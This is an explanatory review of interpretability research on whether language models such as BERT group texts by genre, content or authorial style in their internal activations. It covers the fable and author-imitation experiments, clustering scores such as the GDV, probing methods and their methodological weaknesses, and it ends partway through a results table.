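# Do language models group texts by genre in their internal activations?

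## Text types, activations and how clustering is measured

A language model converts every text it processes into long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat these numbers as coordinates and measure the distances between texts to see which ones the model represents as alike. Suppose a writer retells Aesop's fable of the town mouse and the country mouse, once as science fiction and once as a children's story. The science fiction version might lie closest to other versions of the same fable, or to a science fiction version of a different fable, such as the fox without a tail. *Analyzing Narrative Processing in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Krauss, Hösch and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison in BERT, an encoder model that Google released in 2018, using ten fables in seven versions each. Whether a model groups texts by genre depends a good deal on what one counts as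 a kind of text and how one measures closeness.

### Text type, content and authorial style

Text type is the kind of text a passage is, such as a fable, a science fiction story, a children's story or a news report. Content is the events, characters and subject of a text, whatever the wording. Authorial style is the habits of wording and sentence structure that mark one writer. Retelling the mouse fable as a mystery changes its text type, while retelling it in the manner of Dickens changes its authorial style.

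Research papers do not use these terms consistently. Krauss and colleagues call their seven versions of each fable "writing styles". Banerjee, Schilling and Krauss (2025), in *Exploring Narrative Clustering in Large Language Models*, call the same versions "text types" and reserve "style" for individual authors. Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, use "genre" for broad categories such as instructions, explanation, speech, narrative and code, so a fable and a science fiction story would presumably have the same label. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, count fables as one of 18 genres. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), a paper on a large collection of web pages, uses "register (or genre)". One paper on genre may therefore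 measure much larger differences between texts than another.

Linguists have not settled the matter either. Lee (2001), in *Genres, Registers, Text Types, Domains, and Styles*, describes one tradition that assigns genre by external criteria such as audience and purpose, and text type by linguistic features. On that view, a biography and a novel belong to different genres but may share a text type, since both tend to be third-person narratives in the past tense. Lee admits that in practice "text type" can mean almost anything. He treats register and genre as two ways of looking at the same texts. Register is the language associated with a situation, and genre is a category that a culture recognises. He reserves "style" for an individual's use of language.

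Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, similarly distinguish one person's language habits from the language of a situation. They also point out that computer scientists use "style" broadly enough to include things like positive or negative sentiment, which arguably belongs to content. They cite the linguist Grieve's argument that authors write in subtly different registers. If that is right, authorial style and text type differ more in degree than in kind.

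In practice, changing a text's type usually changes its content too. Krauss and colleagues had GPT-4 produce the new versions of each fable. Their prompt asked it to keep the core message but to "be creative with the settings and styles", and for one version it asked for a science-fiction setting. A new setting changes the content. A science fiction version might move the town mouse to a space station and turn the cheese into rations, whereas a children's version could keep the mice and the larder and only shorten the sentences. If the science fiction versions of ten fables then cluster, they may do so because they are told in a similar way or because they all mention ships and planets.

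### From a text to a single point

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. It then processes these lists through a series of layers, each of which revises every token's list using information from other tokens. The revised lists are that layer's activations. The base version of BERT has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per token, so a 400-token text yields 307,200 numbers at every layer. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at once, which is why Krauss and colleagues used short fables.

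BERT is an encoder, a model that does not write continuous text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it mainly to fill in hidden words, with every token drawing on the words to its left and right in all layers. A generative model, such as Llama or Mistral, learns to predict the next token, and each token can draw only on those before it. To isolate the effect of this difference, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, trained pairs of encoders and generative models on the same data, matching everything except the training objective and the direction in which tokens can look. The encoders did better at classification and retrieval, and the generative models did better at producing text. A finding about BERT may therefore not hold for a generative model, even one of the same size. BERT is still widely used, though, and Weller and colleagues report 90 million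 downloads of its base version in March 2025 alone.

Either kind of model produces one vector (a list of numbers) per token, but a study of clustering needs one vector per text. Pooling reduces the many vectors to one. With BERT, researchers often take the activations of a special classification token that the model places before the text. These can serve as a summary because the activations of every token in BERT can reflect the whole passage. Krauss and colleagues and Banerjee and colleagues both relied on this token alone. However, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), other tokens and intermediate layers hold useful information that is missing from the classification token.

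The same choice would make no sense in a generative model, where the first token has no earlier text to draw on. Only the last token can draw on the full text, and *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025) identifies last-token pooling as the most common choice for these models. However, *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) reports tests in which the quality of last-token vectors fell sharply on longer inputs, and its mathematical analysis finds that an early token's influence on the last one can shrink quickly across layers.

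Averaging over all tokens avoids that problem but dilutes any signal that only a few tokens carry, because each token counts equally, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains. In a 400-token story, a single informative token contributes only 1/400 of the average. Many other methods exist (*PoolBench* (2026) compares 19), but most work on text type uses the special token, the last token or the average.

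### Plots and scores

People cannot visualize 768 dimensions, so studies usually begin with a two-dimensional plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary next most, and so on. The plot uses the first two directions. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) arranges the points on a plane so that the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible.

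Both methods lose information. If the story accounts for most of the variation among a set of texts, the first two PCA axes will separate the texts by story, and a plot of those axes won't show a difference in text type that lies along the fifth. MDS can only approximate the distances between texts on a plane, although Banerjee and colleagues say it preserves them all. At most three points can be equally distant from one another in two dimensions, so a plot of ten equally distant stories must place some closer together than others.

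For this reason, the BERT studies also report a number calculated from every dimension. *How deep is deep enough?* (Schilling, Metzner and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Generalized Discrimination Value (GDV), which measures how well labelled classes separate in any layer of a neural network. For N texts, each represented by D numbers and sorted into L classes, the calculation goes as follows.

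1. Take each dimension separately. Subtract its mean over all the texts, divide by its standard deviation, and halve the result: s = ½ · (x − μ) / σ. No dimension then counts for more merely because its numbers run larger.
2. Within each class, average the straight-line distance over all pairs of texts. Then average these figures over the L classes.
3. For every pair of classes, average the distance from each text in one class to each text in the other. Then average over all L(L − 1)/2 pairs of classes.
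4. Subtract the result of step 3 from the result of step 2, and divide by the square root of D.

In short:

GDV = (mean distance within classes − mean distance between classes) / √D

Straight-line distances grow with the square root of the number of dimensions, so dividing by √D makes it possible to compare a layer of 768 numbers with a layer of 4,096. A GDV near 0 means that texts with the same label lie no closer together than texts with different labels. Values further below 0 mean better separation. In a trial with artificial data, Schilling and colleagues got −0.72 for two distinct clouds of points and −0.14 for two overlapping ones.

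The halving in step 1 sets the lowest possible GDV for two classes of equal size at −1. If all the points in each class coincide, scaling puts the classes at +1 and −1 in every dimension and halving moves them to +½ and −½. The distance between them is then √D, which gives a GDV of −1. This minimum rises with the number of classes, although Schilling and colleagues present the score as comparable across any number of them. For L classes of equal size, the GDV cannot fall below −√(L / (2(L − 1))), which is about −0.76 for seven classes and −0.75 for ten. A study of seven text types and ten stories can therefore compare its two scores fairly, though neither can reach −1.

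Some studies instead report the silhouette score, which compares each text's average distance to other texts in its own class with its average distance to texts in the nearest other class. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values mean better clustering.

### Crossed designs

In most collections of text, content and text type are correlated. For example, the web corpus that Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues used has separate categories for news reports, sports reports and personal blogs. If the sports reports cluster, that may be only because they are all about sport.

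A crossed design breaks this link by putting every story into every text type or style. Krauss and colleagues used ten fables in seven versions each, for 70 texts. Banerjee and colleagues took the opening lines of ten literary works, including *Twelfth Night* and *Three Men in a Boat*, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in the manner of the other nine authors, repeating the process until they had 1,000 texts. Researchers can then label the same points once by story and once by version, and compute a GDV for each labelling. The texts, the model and the pooling stay the same, so any difference between the two scores must come from how the points group under each labelling.

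Crossing fables with text types controls for plot better than for vocabulary, because ten science fiction retellings can still share words that none of the children's versions use. The fable grid also has a smaller flaw. GPT-4 wrote six of the seven versions of each fable and the seventh is the printed original, so that text type also differs from the rest in who wrote it.

### Clustering, reading and use

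Besides measuring distances, researchers can look for a label with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the label from the activations. They train it on some of the labeled texts and test it on the rest; Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues trained on 80% of their texts and tested on the other 20%. Researchers usually score probes by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts assigned to a class that belong there) and recall (the share of texts in a class that the probe finds). Macro F1 averages the scores across classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

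A probe can succeed where the GDV is close to 0, because the GDV weights all dimensions equally, whereas a probe can learn to rely on the few that distinguish the labels. This flexibility is also the standard objection to probes. Krauss and colleagues warn that it can be hard to separate what the model represents from what training the probe has added. To guard against this, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues train the same probes on a copy of the model with random parameters. If those probes do just as well, the label was easy to recover from the input, regardless of what the model had learned.

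Neither method shows that the model uses the label. To test that, researchers have to interfere with the computation, most often by ablation, which means removing a component and seeing what changes. Liu and colleagues removed components whose activity tracks how story-like a text is, and compared the damage to the models' next-word predictions with the damage from removing the same number of randomly chosen components.

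Papers on genre often conflate three questions: whether texts with the same label cluster, whether a probe can detect the label, and whether the model uses it. A yes to one does not settle the others. A probe might detect text type accurately even when the texts cluster by story, and a model might carry a detectable label through all its layers without the label changing its predictions.

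## The case that text type shapes the activations

The idea that text type strongly affects a model's activations comes from one clustering experiment that Krauss and colleagues published in May 2024. They were as interested in the brain as in BERT. Areas of the cerebral cortex have similar structures but do different jobs, and BERT's 12 layers also share one design. If some layers grouped texts by how a story is told and others by what happens in it, that would suggest the layers had specialized during training.

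### The fable experiment

The authors took ten fables from an 1834 edition of Aesop for young readers, including "The Wolf and the House Dog" and "Mercury and the Woodman". They asked GPT-4 to retell each fable in six styles: as an adventure tale, a children's story, a comic story, a mystery, a story in a historical context and a story in a science fiction setting. The printed original was the seventh version. The authors checked the length and content of the retellings before using them.

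They ran the 70 texts through the base version of BERT without further training. They then calculated both GDVs, one with the texts grouped by version and one with them grouped by fable, from the classification token's activations after each layer.

When the texts were labelled by version, they separated best after the first layer. Separation then worsened until layer 7 and improved again toward the end. When they were labelled by fable, they separated best after layers 4 and 5, and separation improved again in layers 10 to 12. (One sentence in the paper calls the rise in GDV up to layer 7 "maximum class separation", which contradicts the paper's own definition of the GDV and looks like a mistake.) Krauss and colleagues conclude that BERT processes style earlier than content, and they suggest that the last layers may merge the two.

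Their other measure, the entropy of distances distribution (EDD), shows little clustering. It ignores the labels and measures only whether the points form clumps. A value of 1 means the points are spread evenly, and lower values mean they clump. The EDD stayed above 0.847 in every layer, and the authors write that "no clear cluster" emerged, only weak and partial ones in layers 1 to 4. This is compatible with the GDV results, because the average positions of different text types can differ slightly without the texts forming separate clumps. The effect of text type in BERT seems to be of this kind.

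The early peak suggests that the effect comes from which words a text contains and where they stand. Before the first layer, the classification token has the same vector in every text. Ramezani, Schilling and Krauss (2025), in *Analysis of argument structure constructions in the large language model BERT*, trained a classifier on that vector to tell four grammatical constructions apart, and it did no better than chance (25%). In the first layer, the classification token takes in a weighted average of all the tokens, each of which still carries only its own identity and position. The way the words combine therefore cannot yet help separate a science fiction version from a children's version after layer 1.

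Grammatical constructions depend on how words combine, and they seem to appear in later layers than text type does. Ramezani and colleagues found that the classification token grouped sentences by construction best in layer 2. With naturally occurring sentences, *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) found that four constructions still overlapped extensively in the first two layers. Text type may appear earlier because a rough count of words reveals much about it.

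### What the crossed design rules out

The best argument for text type rests on the crossed design. If the science fiction texts lie closer to one another than to the mysteries, the cause must be something introduced in the retelling, since a shared plot can't explain it.

Any tendency to group by story makes a negative GDV for text type slightly harder to reach. Two texts of the same type never share a fable, but 10 of the 100 pairs between any two types do, so grouping by story shortens the average distance between types. If all seven versions of each fable sat at exactly the same point, and the ten fables were equally far apart, the GDV for text type would be about +0.07 instead of 0. A negative score means that grouping by text type outweighs this effect.

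Likewise, perfect grouping by text type would raise the GDV for story to about +0.11. A layer that groups well by one label will therefore tend to score a little worse on the other. This trade-off could explain some of the contrast between layer 1 and layers 4 and 5, but probably only a small part, because the clusters are so weak.

The setting still varies, however. Two of the six requests to GPT-4, one for a historical context and one for a science fiction setting, don't specify how to tell the story. The crossed design therefore supports the claim that retelling a fable moves it in a consistent direction, but gives much weaker support to the claim that this direction corresponds to genre in a literary sense.

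### Why predicting words should favor text type

There is also a theoretical reason to expect activations to reflect text type. Language models learn by predicting words, and the type of text narrows down which words are likely. After "The mouse opened the", the next word might well be "door" or "cupboard" in a children's story, while "airlock" becomes plausible in science fiction. A model that can identify the text type from the opening lines can use it in every later prediction, so training should favor identifying it early.

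Experiments with labelled training data support the first half of this argument, that the information is useful. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that models learned more efficiently when they received each document's web address during training. The gain was just as large when the researchers replaced the addresses with hashes, strings of characters that carry no meaning but still show which documents belong together. Short topic labels such as "gaming forum" gave similar results, so information about which group a text belongs to evidently helps a model learn.

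Most models get no such labels, however, and have to infer the group from the text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested whether they can, using artificial languages in which hidden labels determine the rules that generate each document. Classifiers could recover the labels from the activations of models trained without them, even when the prompt was short. For models trained with detailed labels, the classifiers' accuracy on the shortest prompts was around chance. Apparently, models given the labels in training do not learn to infer them from a few words. BERT was trained without labels.

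Similar evidence comes from real literature. *What's in a prompt?* (2025) reports that excerpts of only 10 to 100 tokens from different novels separate in a model's activations, regardless of which word the model is about to predict. Models' activations therefore contain some information about the kind of passage, beyond the next word. But novels also differ in their characters and subjects, so the result does not isolate the effect of text type.

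*Beyond URLs* (2025) provides the strongest evidence against this view. It compared a normally trained model with models that received various labels during training, and probes for authorship, topic and document quality all did worst on the normally trained model. The artificial languages gave the opposite result, perhaps because their hidden labels completely determine a document's rules, whereas real texts follow the conventions of their type only loosely. Ordinary training seems to leave much of this information unextracted.

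The argument from prediction is also only loosely connected to the fable result. It implies that a model should recognize the text type early in the text, whereas Krauss and colleagues found the best grouping in the early layers. BERT reads the whole fable at once, so its early layers don't correspond to the early part of the text. The argument also doesn't imply that text type should dominate the distances between texts, since a model could use it for every prediction while storing it in only a few dimensions.

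### How much 70 fables can support

Seventy texts is a small sample for a space of 768 dimensions. Distances between points tend to become more similar as the number of dimensions grows, and *On perfect clustering of high dimension, low sample size data* (2016) attributes the poor performance of many clustering methods that rely on straight-line distance to this effect. A real grouping may therefore produce a weak score, but noise could also produce one, and Krauss and colleagues report no test that would distinguish the two.

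Such a test would be easy to run. One would shuffle the seven version labels within each fable, recalculate the GDV for all 12 layers, record the lowest value, and repeat this a few thousand times. If the shuffled labels rarely produced a score as low as the real one, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Taking the lowest value each time matters because the authors also picked the best of 12 layers. Two of them have since used tests of this general kind in Kissane, Schilling and Krauss (2026), which combines the GDV with permutation tests to study how BERT represents verbs such as "give up".

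The originals are a further problem, because BERT could separate them from GPT-4's texts by their old-fashioned English alone. Six of the 21 pairs of text types in the GDV compare the originals with one of GPT-4's versions, and those six pairs could bring the score below zero even if BERT did not separate the adventure tales, comedies and mysteries at all. Recalculating the GDV without the originals would settle this, but the paper does not do so.

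Length could produce clusters too. The retellings were checked for suitable length, but the paper does not report the average length of each version. If GPT-4 tended to write longer mysteries than children's stories, the difference could affect the first layer's activations, because the average that the classification token receives includes information about each token's position. A 400-token text has positions that a 250-token text lacks. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of fiction written by language models, statistically removes the effect of length from length-sensitive measures, and the same adjustment would have improved the fable data.

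Layout is less of a concern because BERT's tokenizer discards line breaks. But titles and stock openings do reach the model. If GPT-4 put a heading above each retelling or began every children's story with "Once upon a time", those few repeated words could make the activations for those texts more similar. The paper does not report whether such headings or openings were removed.

Because GPT-4 wrote all the new versions, the clusters may also reflect the way GPT-4 writes. If it has one template for mysteries, ten of its mysteries will lie closer together than ten by different people, and text type will look more important than it is. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) examined Chinese genre fiction by several language models and found that the events in nearly all the stories unfolded in the same way, while human authors who followed the same conventions varied more. Milička, Marklová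 and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, compared 16 models with human writers to find how their use of register differs.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction. According to *Narrative Flattening*, the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot reduces the thematic, emotional and stylistic variety of its fiction. GPT-4's comedies and adventure tales might therefore resemble each other more than human ones do, which would weaken the clusters. Finding out which effect is larger would require retellings by people, or at least by several different models.

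It is also difficult to get a model to change only the style of a text. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to generate pairs of news headlines with the same content but different styles, and pairs with the same style but different content. The researchers then trained a system on these pairs to separate style from content, but it did so poorly. It mostly learned the headline's grammatical structure as "style", because the prompt for preserving style had mainly preserved that structure. Similarly, "science fiction" in the fable experiment means whatever GPT-4 wrote as a science fiction setting.

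One could measure the effect of setting separately. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition on judging whether stories are similar, used ten models to retell plots with new names, places and details, always as short Wikipedia-style summaries. This reverses the fable design by changing the setting and keeping the text type the same. If BERT's activations shifted as much for such retellings as they did for the science fiction fables, setting alone could explain the shift.

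Finally, the experiment covers only BERT's classification token. BERT was trained both to fill in hidden words and to judge whether one passage follows another, and it used the classification token for the second task. Subject and manner are both useful clues for that task. Modern generative models do not train on it and have no equivalent token, so they may not produce the same pattern.

### How "no clear cluster" became "strong clustering"

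Eight months later, Banerjee and colleagues introduced the word "strong" to the discussion in a paper that shares two authors with the fable study. They had tested imitations of ten individual writers and found almost no clustering by author. In the abstract, they contrast this with text types, for which strong clustering "might occur". In the conclusion, they mention "the potential for strong clustering" when stories become fables, science fiction or children's stories, and attribute this to "prior studies". They then say that BERT is sensitive to clear changes of text type and less so to the subtler differences between authors.

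Despite the plural, the citation gives only one reference, number 35, which is the fable paper. Krauss and colleagues never call the clustering by text type strong. They write in the abstract that the activations cluster by style in an early layer, but they state in the results that no clear cluster emerged. They plot the GDV only as curves and do not print the values, so "strong" cannot refer to any figure in their text.

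For comparison, Schilling and colleagues measured the GDV in networks trained to sort images into classes. By the end of its steepest fall, the score had reached about −0.4 for handwritten digits, −0.3 for pictures of clothing and −0.1 for a harder set of photographs. A claim of strong clustering by text type would need a GDV to compare with these scores. It would also need text types and authors in the same dataset, because the two BERT studies used different stories and different numbers of texts. Banerjee and colleagues did not include text types in their own experiment, so "might occur" is a fair way to state their hypothesis. The later statement that BERT is sensitive to text type presents the hypothesis as more or less established.

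### Is there a repetition on newer models?

Nobody appears to have repeated the crossed fable design on a generative model from 2025 or 2026, although it would take very little computing power. Krauss and colleagues ran their analysis on an ordinary personal computer and point out that the method works with any pre-trained language model. Studies of generative models have used other designs. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues trained genre probes on Mistral-7B, and Liu and colleagues ran 13,530 texts, including 258 fables, through models such as Llama-3.1-8B. Each genre in Liu and colleagues' set has its own stories, so genre and content vary together.

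*Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (Icard, Zve and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment most similar to the fable experiment. It used 73 versions of the anecdote about a bus journey that Raymond Queneau retells in different styles in *Exercises in Style*, and 73 of Félix Fénéon's very short news items, which cover many topics in one ironic tone. GPT-4o then rewrote Queneau's texts in Fénéon's style and Fénéon's items in Queneau's 73 styles. This gave four groups of texts, with topic and style each either fixed or varied, in both French and English.

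The study ran all of these texts through 12 embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for purposes such as search, and measured how widely each group spread around its center. Texts on many topics in one style spread more widely than texts on one topic in many styles in 9 of the 12 models for French and in 11 for English. When the topics already varied, varying the style too widened the spread in every model. When every text was about the bus journey, the English results were mixed, and in six models the texts in varied styles were significantly less spread out than those in a single style.

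These results favor content over style, but they do not test whether texts cluster by type. Each of Queneau's styles occurs only once per group, so there are no sets of ten sonnets or ten official letters to form clusters. The study also used only each model's final vector, so style may matter more in the early layers, as it did in BERT.

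## The case that content outweighs style

An experiment that Banerjee and colleagues published in January 2025 provides the clearest evidence that BERT's activations depend more on a text's content than on its style. It has the same crossed design as the fable experiment, with authors in place of text types.

### Ten openings in ten styles

Besides *Twelfth Night* and *Three Men in a Boat*, the ten works include *Jane Eyre*, *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, Poe's "The Tell-Tale Heart", George R. R. Martin's fantasy novel *A Dance with Dragons* and Dan Brown's thriller *Angels and Demons*. The researchers told GPT-4 to act as an expert in comparative literature who knew these writers well, then asked it to rewrite each text in the other nine styles. One round gave 100 texts, counting the originals. They repeated the process to reach 1,000 because they wanted more texts than a BERT vector has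 dimensions (768) before running PCA.

They recorded the classification token's vector at 13 points: at BERT's input and after each of its 12 layers. At the input, the token has the same vector in every text, so all distances between texts are zero and the GDV's scaling step would divide by zero. The paper does not explain how they handled this, but its statement that the texts cluster by story "across all layers" can only apply to the other 12 points.

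In those layers the result is lopsided. When the researchers colored the points by story, the PCA and MDS plots showed compact clusters with almost no outliers. The GDV by story was "highly negative" and fell further in the later layers. When they colored the same points by author, no clusters appeared, and the GDV stayed close to zero or slightly above it. (Tight grouping by story is enough to push the other score a little above zero in a crossed design.)

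Banerjee and colleagues conclude that BERT prioritizes meaning over style and does not prominently encode the habits of individual writers. But the difference between the two scores could also come from the texts. GPT-4 may have changed the style too little, or it may have kept so much of the wording that any method would have grouped the texts by story.

### Were the styles there to find?

None of the 900 rewrites was written by the author it imitates. If GPT-4's imitations of Dickens and Saki sound much alike, the texts will not cluster by author, however sensitive BERT is to style. The paper reports no check on the imitations, such as asking readers or a classifier to name the intended author.

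*Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) ran such a check on newer models. The researchers took the writer Stéphane Tufféry's 96 versions of a story about a bus journey in Paris. They had GPT-4o, a Mistral model and a Gemini model rewrite each version once in the style of Proust, once in the style of Céline and once in the style of Yourcenar, which produced 864 imitations. They also trained a classifier on real passages by the three novelists, using the frequencies of short strings of characters. It matched 96.6% of held-out real passages to the right novelist, but only 66.4% of the imitations, where guessing would get a third right. The figure was lowest for GPT-4o's imitations, at 55.9%, and for its imitations of Proust it was 49%.

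These figures probably make the imitations look worse than they are. All the real passages by each writer came from a single novel, so the classifier could have learned that novel's names and subjects along with the writer's style, and those would not help it classify a passage about a bus journey. Still, many of the imitations evidently lacked the surface habits of the writers they imitated, and GPT-4's imitations for the BERT experiment may well have had the same weakness.

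The French study also examined how 13 embedding models represent these texts. On a two-dimensional map from one of the models, the real passages by the three novelists formed separate groups, while the three sets of imitations overlapped heavily, with the imitations of Céline the most distinct. This is similar to what Banerjee and colleagues found. The researchers then tested whether differences between texts in sentence length, word classes, letters or names correlated with differences in their distance from the center of their group. The correlations were significant but small. The largest was 0.21 for the real novelists, which corresponds to less than 5% of the variation, and 0.175 for the imitations. Some trace of style seems to survive imitation, although it was already faint in the real passages.

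A few lines may be enough to show an author's style. *Looking for the inner music* (Hicke and Mimno, 2025) reports that language models can identify the characteristics of much shorter literary passages than researchers had thought feasible. *What's in a prompt?* tested this on the activations of Llama-3.2-1B, a small generative model. Given 64-token excerpts from George Eliot's *Silas Marner* and Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*, a linear probe on the deeper layers could tell the two books apart more than 90% of the time.

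Different novels also differ in content, so a probe trained on 13 books, several by the same writers, gave the more telling result. It confused two Woolf novels with each other at a rate of 44.8%, compared with 2.1% for a Woolf novel and another author's. For Austen the rates were 37.5% and 1.5%. If the probe had relied only on names and events, it should have confused an author's books with each other no more than with anyone else's. So activations can encode an author's style in passages of this length, at least when the author really wrote them. That suggests the imitations are a bigger problem for the BERT experiment than the length of its excerpts.

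Dickens never wrote the opening of *Angels and Demons*, so real passages alone can't fill a complete grid of stories and authors. The best available remedy is probably to keep only the imitations that an independent classifier, trained on several books per author, attributes to the intended author.

### What the rewrites left unchanged

Nine rewrites of each of the ten openings, repeated ten times, make 900 texts, and the ten originals bring the total to 910. To reach 1,000, the researchers must have counted each original ten times, unless GPT-4 also rewrote each opening in its own author's style, which the paper does not mention.

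Identical copies sit at distance zero, so they tighten any cluster they belong to, but the effect here is tiny. Each story has 100 texts, which make 4,950 pairs, and only 45 of those would be pairs of identical originals. The same 45 pairs also share an author, so they lower both scores equally, by less than 0.01. The ten rewrites of one opening in one author's style are presumably similar too, and they also affect both scores equally. Duplication therefore can't explain why the texts cluster by story and not by author. However, the experiment is smaller than it looks, since the 1,000 texts contain only ten stories and ten styles.

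A more serious problem is that the rewritten texts may keep words from the originals. GPT-4 was told to change the style, and nothing in the paper suggests that it had to change names, places or objects. *The Hound of the Baskervilles* opens with Sherlock Holmes at the breakfast table, and a version in the manner of Jerome K. Jerome would presumably still have Holmes and the breakfast. *A Dance with Dragons* opens with a warg, a creature that none of the other nine works contains. If "warg" occurs in all 100 versions of that opening and in none of the other 900 texts, a simple word count would group those versions as well as BERT does. Calculating the GDV from word counts and comparing it with the GDV from BERT would test this without any new texts.

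The stories also differ in genre. Banerjee and colleagues describe the Conan Doyle novel as a thriller, the Martin novel as fantasy and the Jerome novel as humorous, and *Twelfth Night* is a play. An opening about a warg is still fantasy when it is written in Saki's style instead of Martin's. The design separates story from author but not from genre, so some of the clustering "by content" could be clustering by genre in a broad sense. The fable experiment is better in this respect because every fable appears in every version.

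### Topic against form in other models

Other experiments have set topic and style against each other. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models and simpler methods on 96 datasets about style. In one type of test, a model has to match texts by style when an extra text matches by topic. The simplest version has two candidates, one in the right style and one on the same topic, so guessing would be right half the time, and less often in versions with more texts. Averaged over the English tests, the large version of BERT chose correctly in 21.6% of cases. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a much larger and more recent model built for search, scored 23.1%. Even StyleDistance, which its developers trained specifically to ignore topic, scored only 44%.

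The same benchmark shows how much apparent sensitivity to authors depends on topic. One set of tests measures how well a model can tell whether two passages have the same author. Topic can help with the easy pairs but not the hard ones, whose passages share no content. DeBERTa-v3-large, a successor to BERT, scored 77.7 on the easy pairs, 62.9 on the medium ones and 55.9 on the hard ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. STAR, a model trained to recognize authors, fell from 88.4 on the easy pairs to 58.3 on the hard ones.

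This supports ranking content above style, but not the stronger claim that BERT hardly encodes style. Rivera Soto and colleagues also had models search a large pool for other texts by the same author. Without any training for the task, BERT scored 58.9, ahead of the best general-purpose embedding model in their main comparison (49.9) and well behind the best specialized one (77.6). Authors in those pools may tend to write about the same topics, which would help BERT. The benchmark also averaged BERT's activations over all tokens instead of using the classification token, so the average may have included information that the 2025 experiment missed.

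*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar but smaller test of generative models. It used 688 short texts in 241 matched sets, each expressing one idea in two or three forms. For example, one set contains "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". The author ran the texts through GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and Gemma 2 9B, which has 9 billion.

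Before comparing texts, the study passed the model's activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites them as a much longer list of features, each of which ideally responds to one recognizable kind of input. The author then examined whether texts with the same topic have similar lists overall, and what the "specialists" respond to, meaning the features that are active for one category of text and rarely for others.

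Overall, the texts grouped by topic. The silhouette score was higher for topic than for form by 0.042 in GPT-2 and 0.080 in Gemma, which are small gaps for a score that runs from −1 to 1. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have no active features in common, gave the same ranking. In the summary table, texts on the same topic averaged 0.503 in GPT-2 and texts on different topics averaged 0.137. For Gemma, the averages were 0.825 and 0.695. The body of the post gives 0.53 and 0.14 for GPT-2, and 0.93 and 0.80 for Gemma, for what seems to be the same comparison, and does not explain the discrepancy. The gap between same and different topics is similar in both sets of numbers, so the conclusion does not depend on which set is right.

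Different forms of one topic, by contrast, shared few specialists. The average overlap was 0.151 in GPT-2 and 0.181 in Gemma, where 1 means identical sets. The study compared the top five specialists for each form, so these averages correspond to between one and two shared features out of five. In about a third of the comparisons, the two forms shared none. The study's definition of a specialist does not by itself explain the low overlap, because it did not penalize features for responding to other forms of the same topic. A feature that responds to arithmetic in general could have counted as a specialist for both "8-3" and "Eight minus three".

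A model can have features that respond sharply to form while its texts still group by topic overall. A similarity score across all features adds up thousands of contributions, and a few form-specific features can't outweigh the many that are moderately active for a whole topic. In Gemma, texts on the same topic in different forms shared 60% of their 20 most active features, compared with 19% in GPT-2.

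However, the study's categories make "topic" a doubtful label. There are seven: simple math, complex math, Python, non-English, social, formal and conversational. Only the two kinds of math are clearly subjects. Python is a programming language, and the non-English texts are phrases in Spanish, French and German. The "social" texts all have one version that uses slang and emoji. The "formal" category includes sentences about a laboratory observation, a statute and a statistical correlation, which share little besides their register. When such texts group together, the study counts this as grouping by meaning, but it could equally be called grouping by text type.

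In Gemma, the formal category had a slightly negative silhouette score because its texts overlapped with the conversational ones, which suggests that register alone groups texts poorly. But the category also includes a plain version of each formal sentence ("We saw this happen in the lab"), so it is not consistently formal. The study examined four layers in each model, and texts grouped by topic at all four in GPT-2 but only at the last in Gemma. Most of the texts are single phrases or sentences, so the study can't show how either model would arrange whole stories.

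Icard and colleagues' study of Queneau's bus anecdote avoids the problem with categories, and it found that topic spread texts more widely than style in most embedding models. Together, these results make it fairly likely that subject matter affects the overall distances between texts more than an author's style does, in models well beyond BERT. It is less clear whether that extends to the story itself.

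### Plot or vocabulary?

"Content" can mean the sequence of events in a text or the people, places and things it mentions. The first few lines of a novel contain many of these but very little plot. *Jane Eyre*, for example, begins with the remark that a walk was impossible that day. The story of a governess and her employer can hardly explain why 100 versions of that opening group together. Banerjee and colleagues call their clusters "narrative content", but their texts are better suited to testing for subject and setting than for plot.

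The fables, by contrast, contain complete plots, and GPT-4 moved some of them to new settings. Krauss and colleagues found that the fables grouped only weakly by story. We would expect this if the clusters depend mostly on names and settings and little on plot, but it is not conclusive because the two experiments differ in other ways. Ten Aesop fables resemble each other more than a Shakespeare comedy resembles a Dan Brown thriller, which would also make the fables harder to separate.

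A direct test is to change the names and see whether a model still recognizes the story. Hatzel and Biemann (2024), in *Story Embeddings*, did this with summaries of fictional works from different language editions of Wikipedia, machine-translated into English. For each of almost 10,000 summaries, they checked whether the closest other summary described the same work. They then repeated the test with names replaced consistently within each summary, so that two summaries of the same novel no longer shared the heroine's name.

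| Model | Correct with original names | Correct with replaced names |
|---|---|---|
| doc2vec, an older method based on fixed word vectors | 51.3% | 51.3% |
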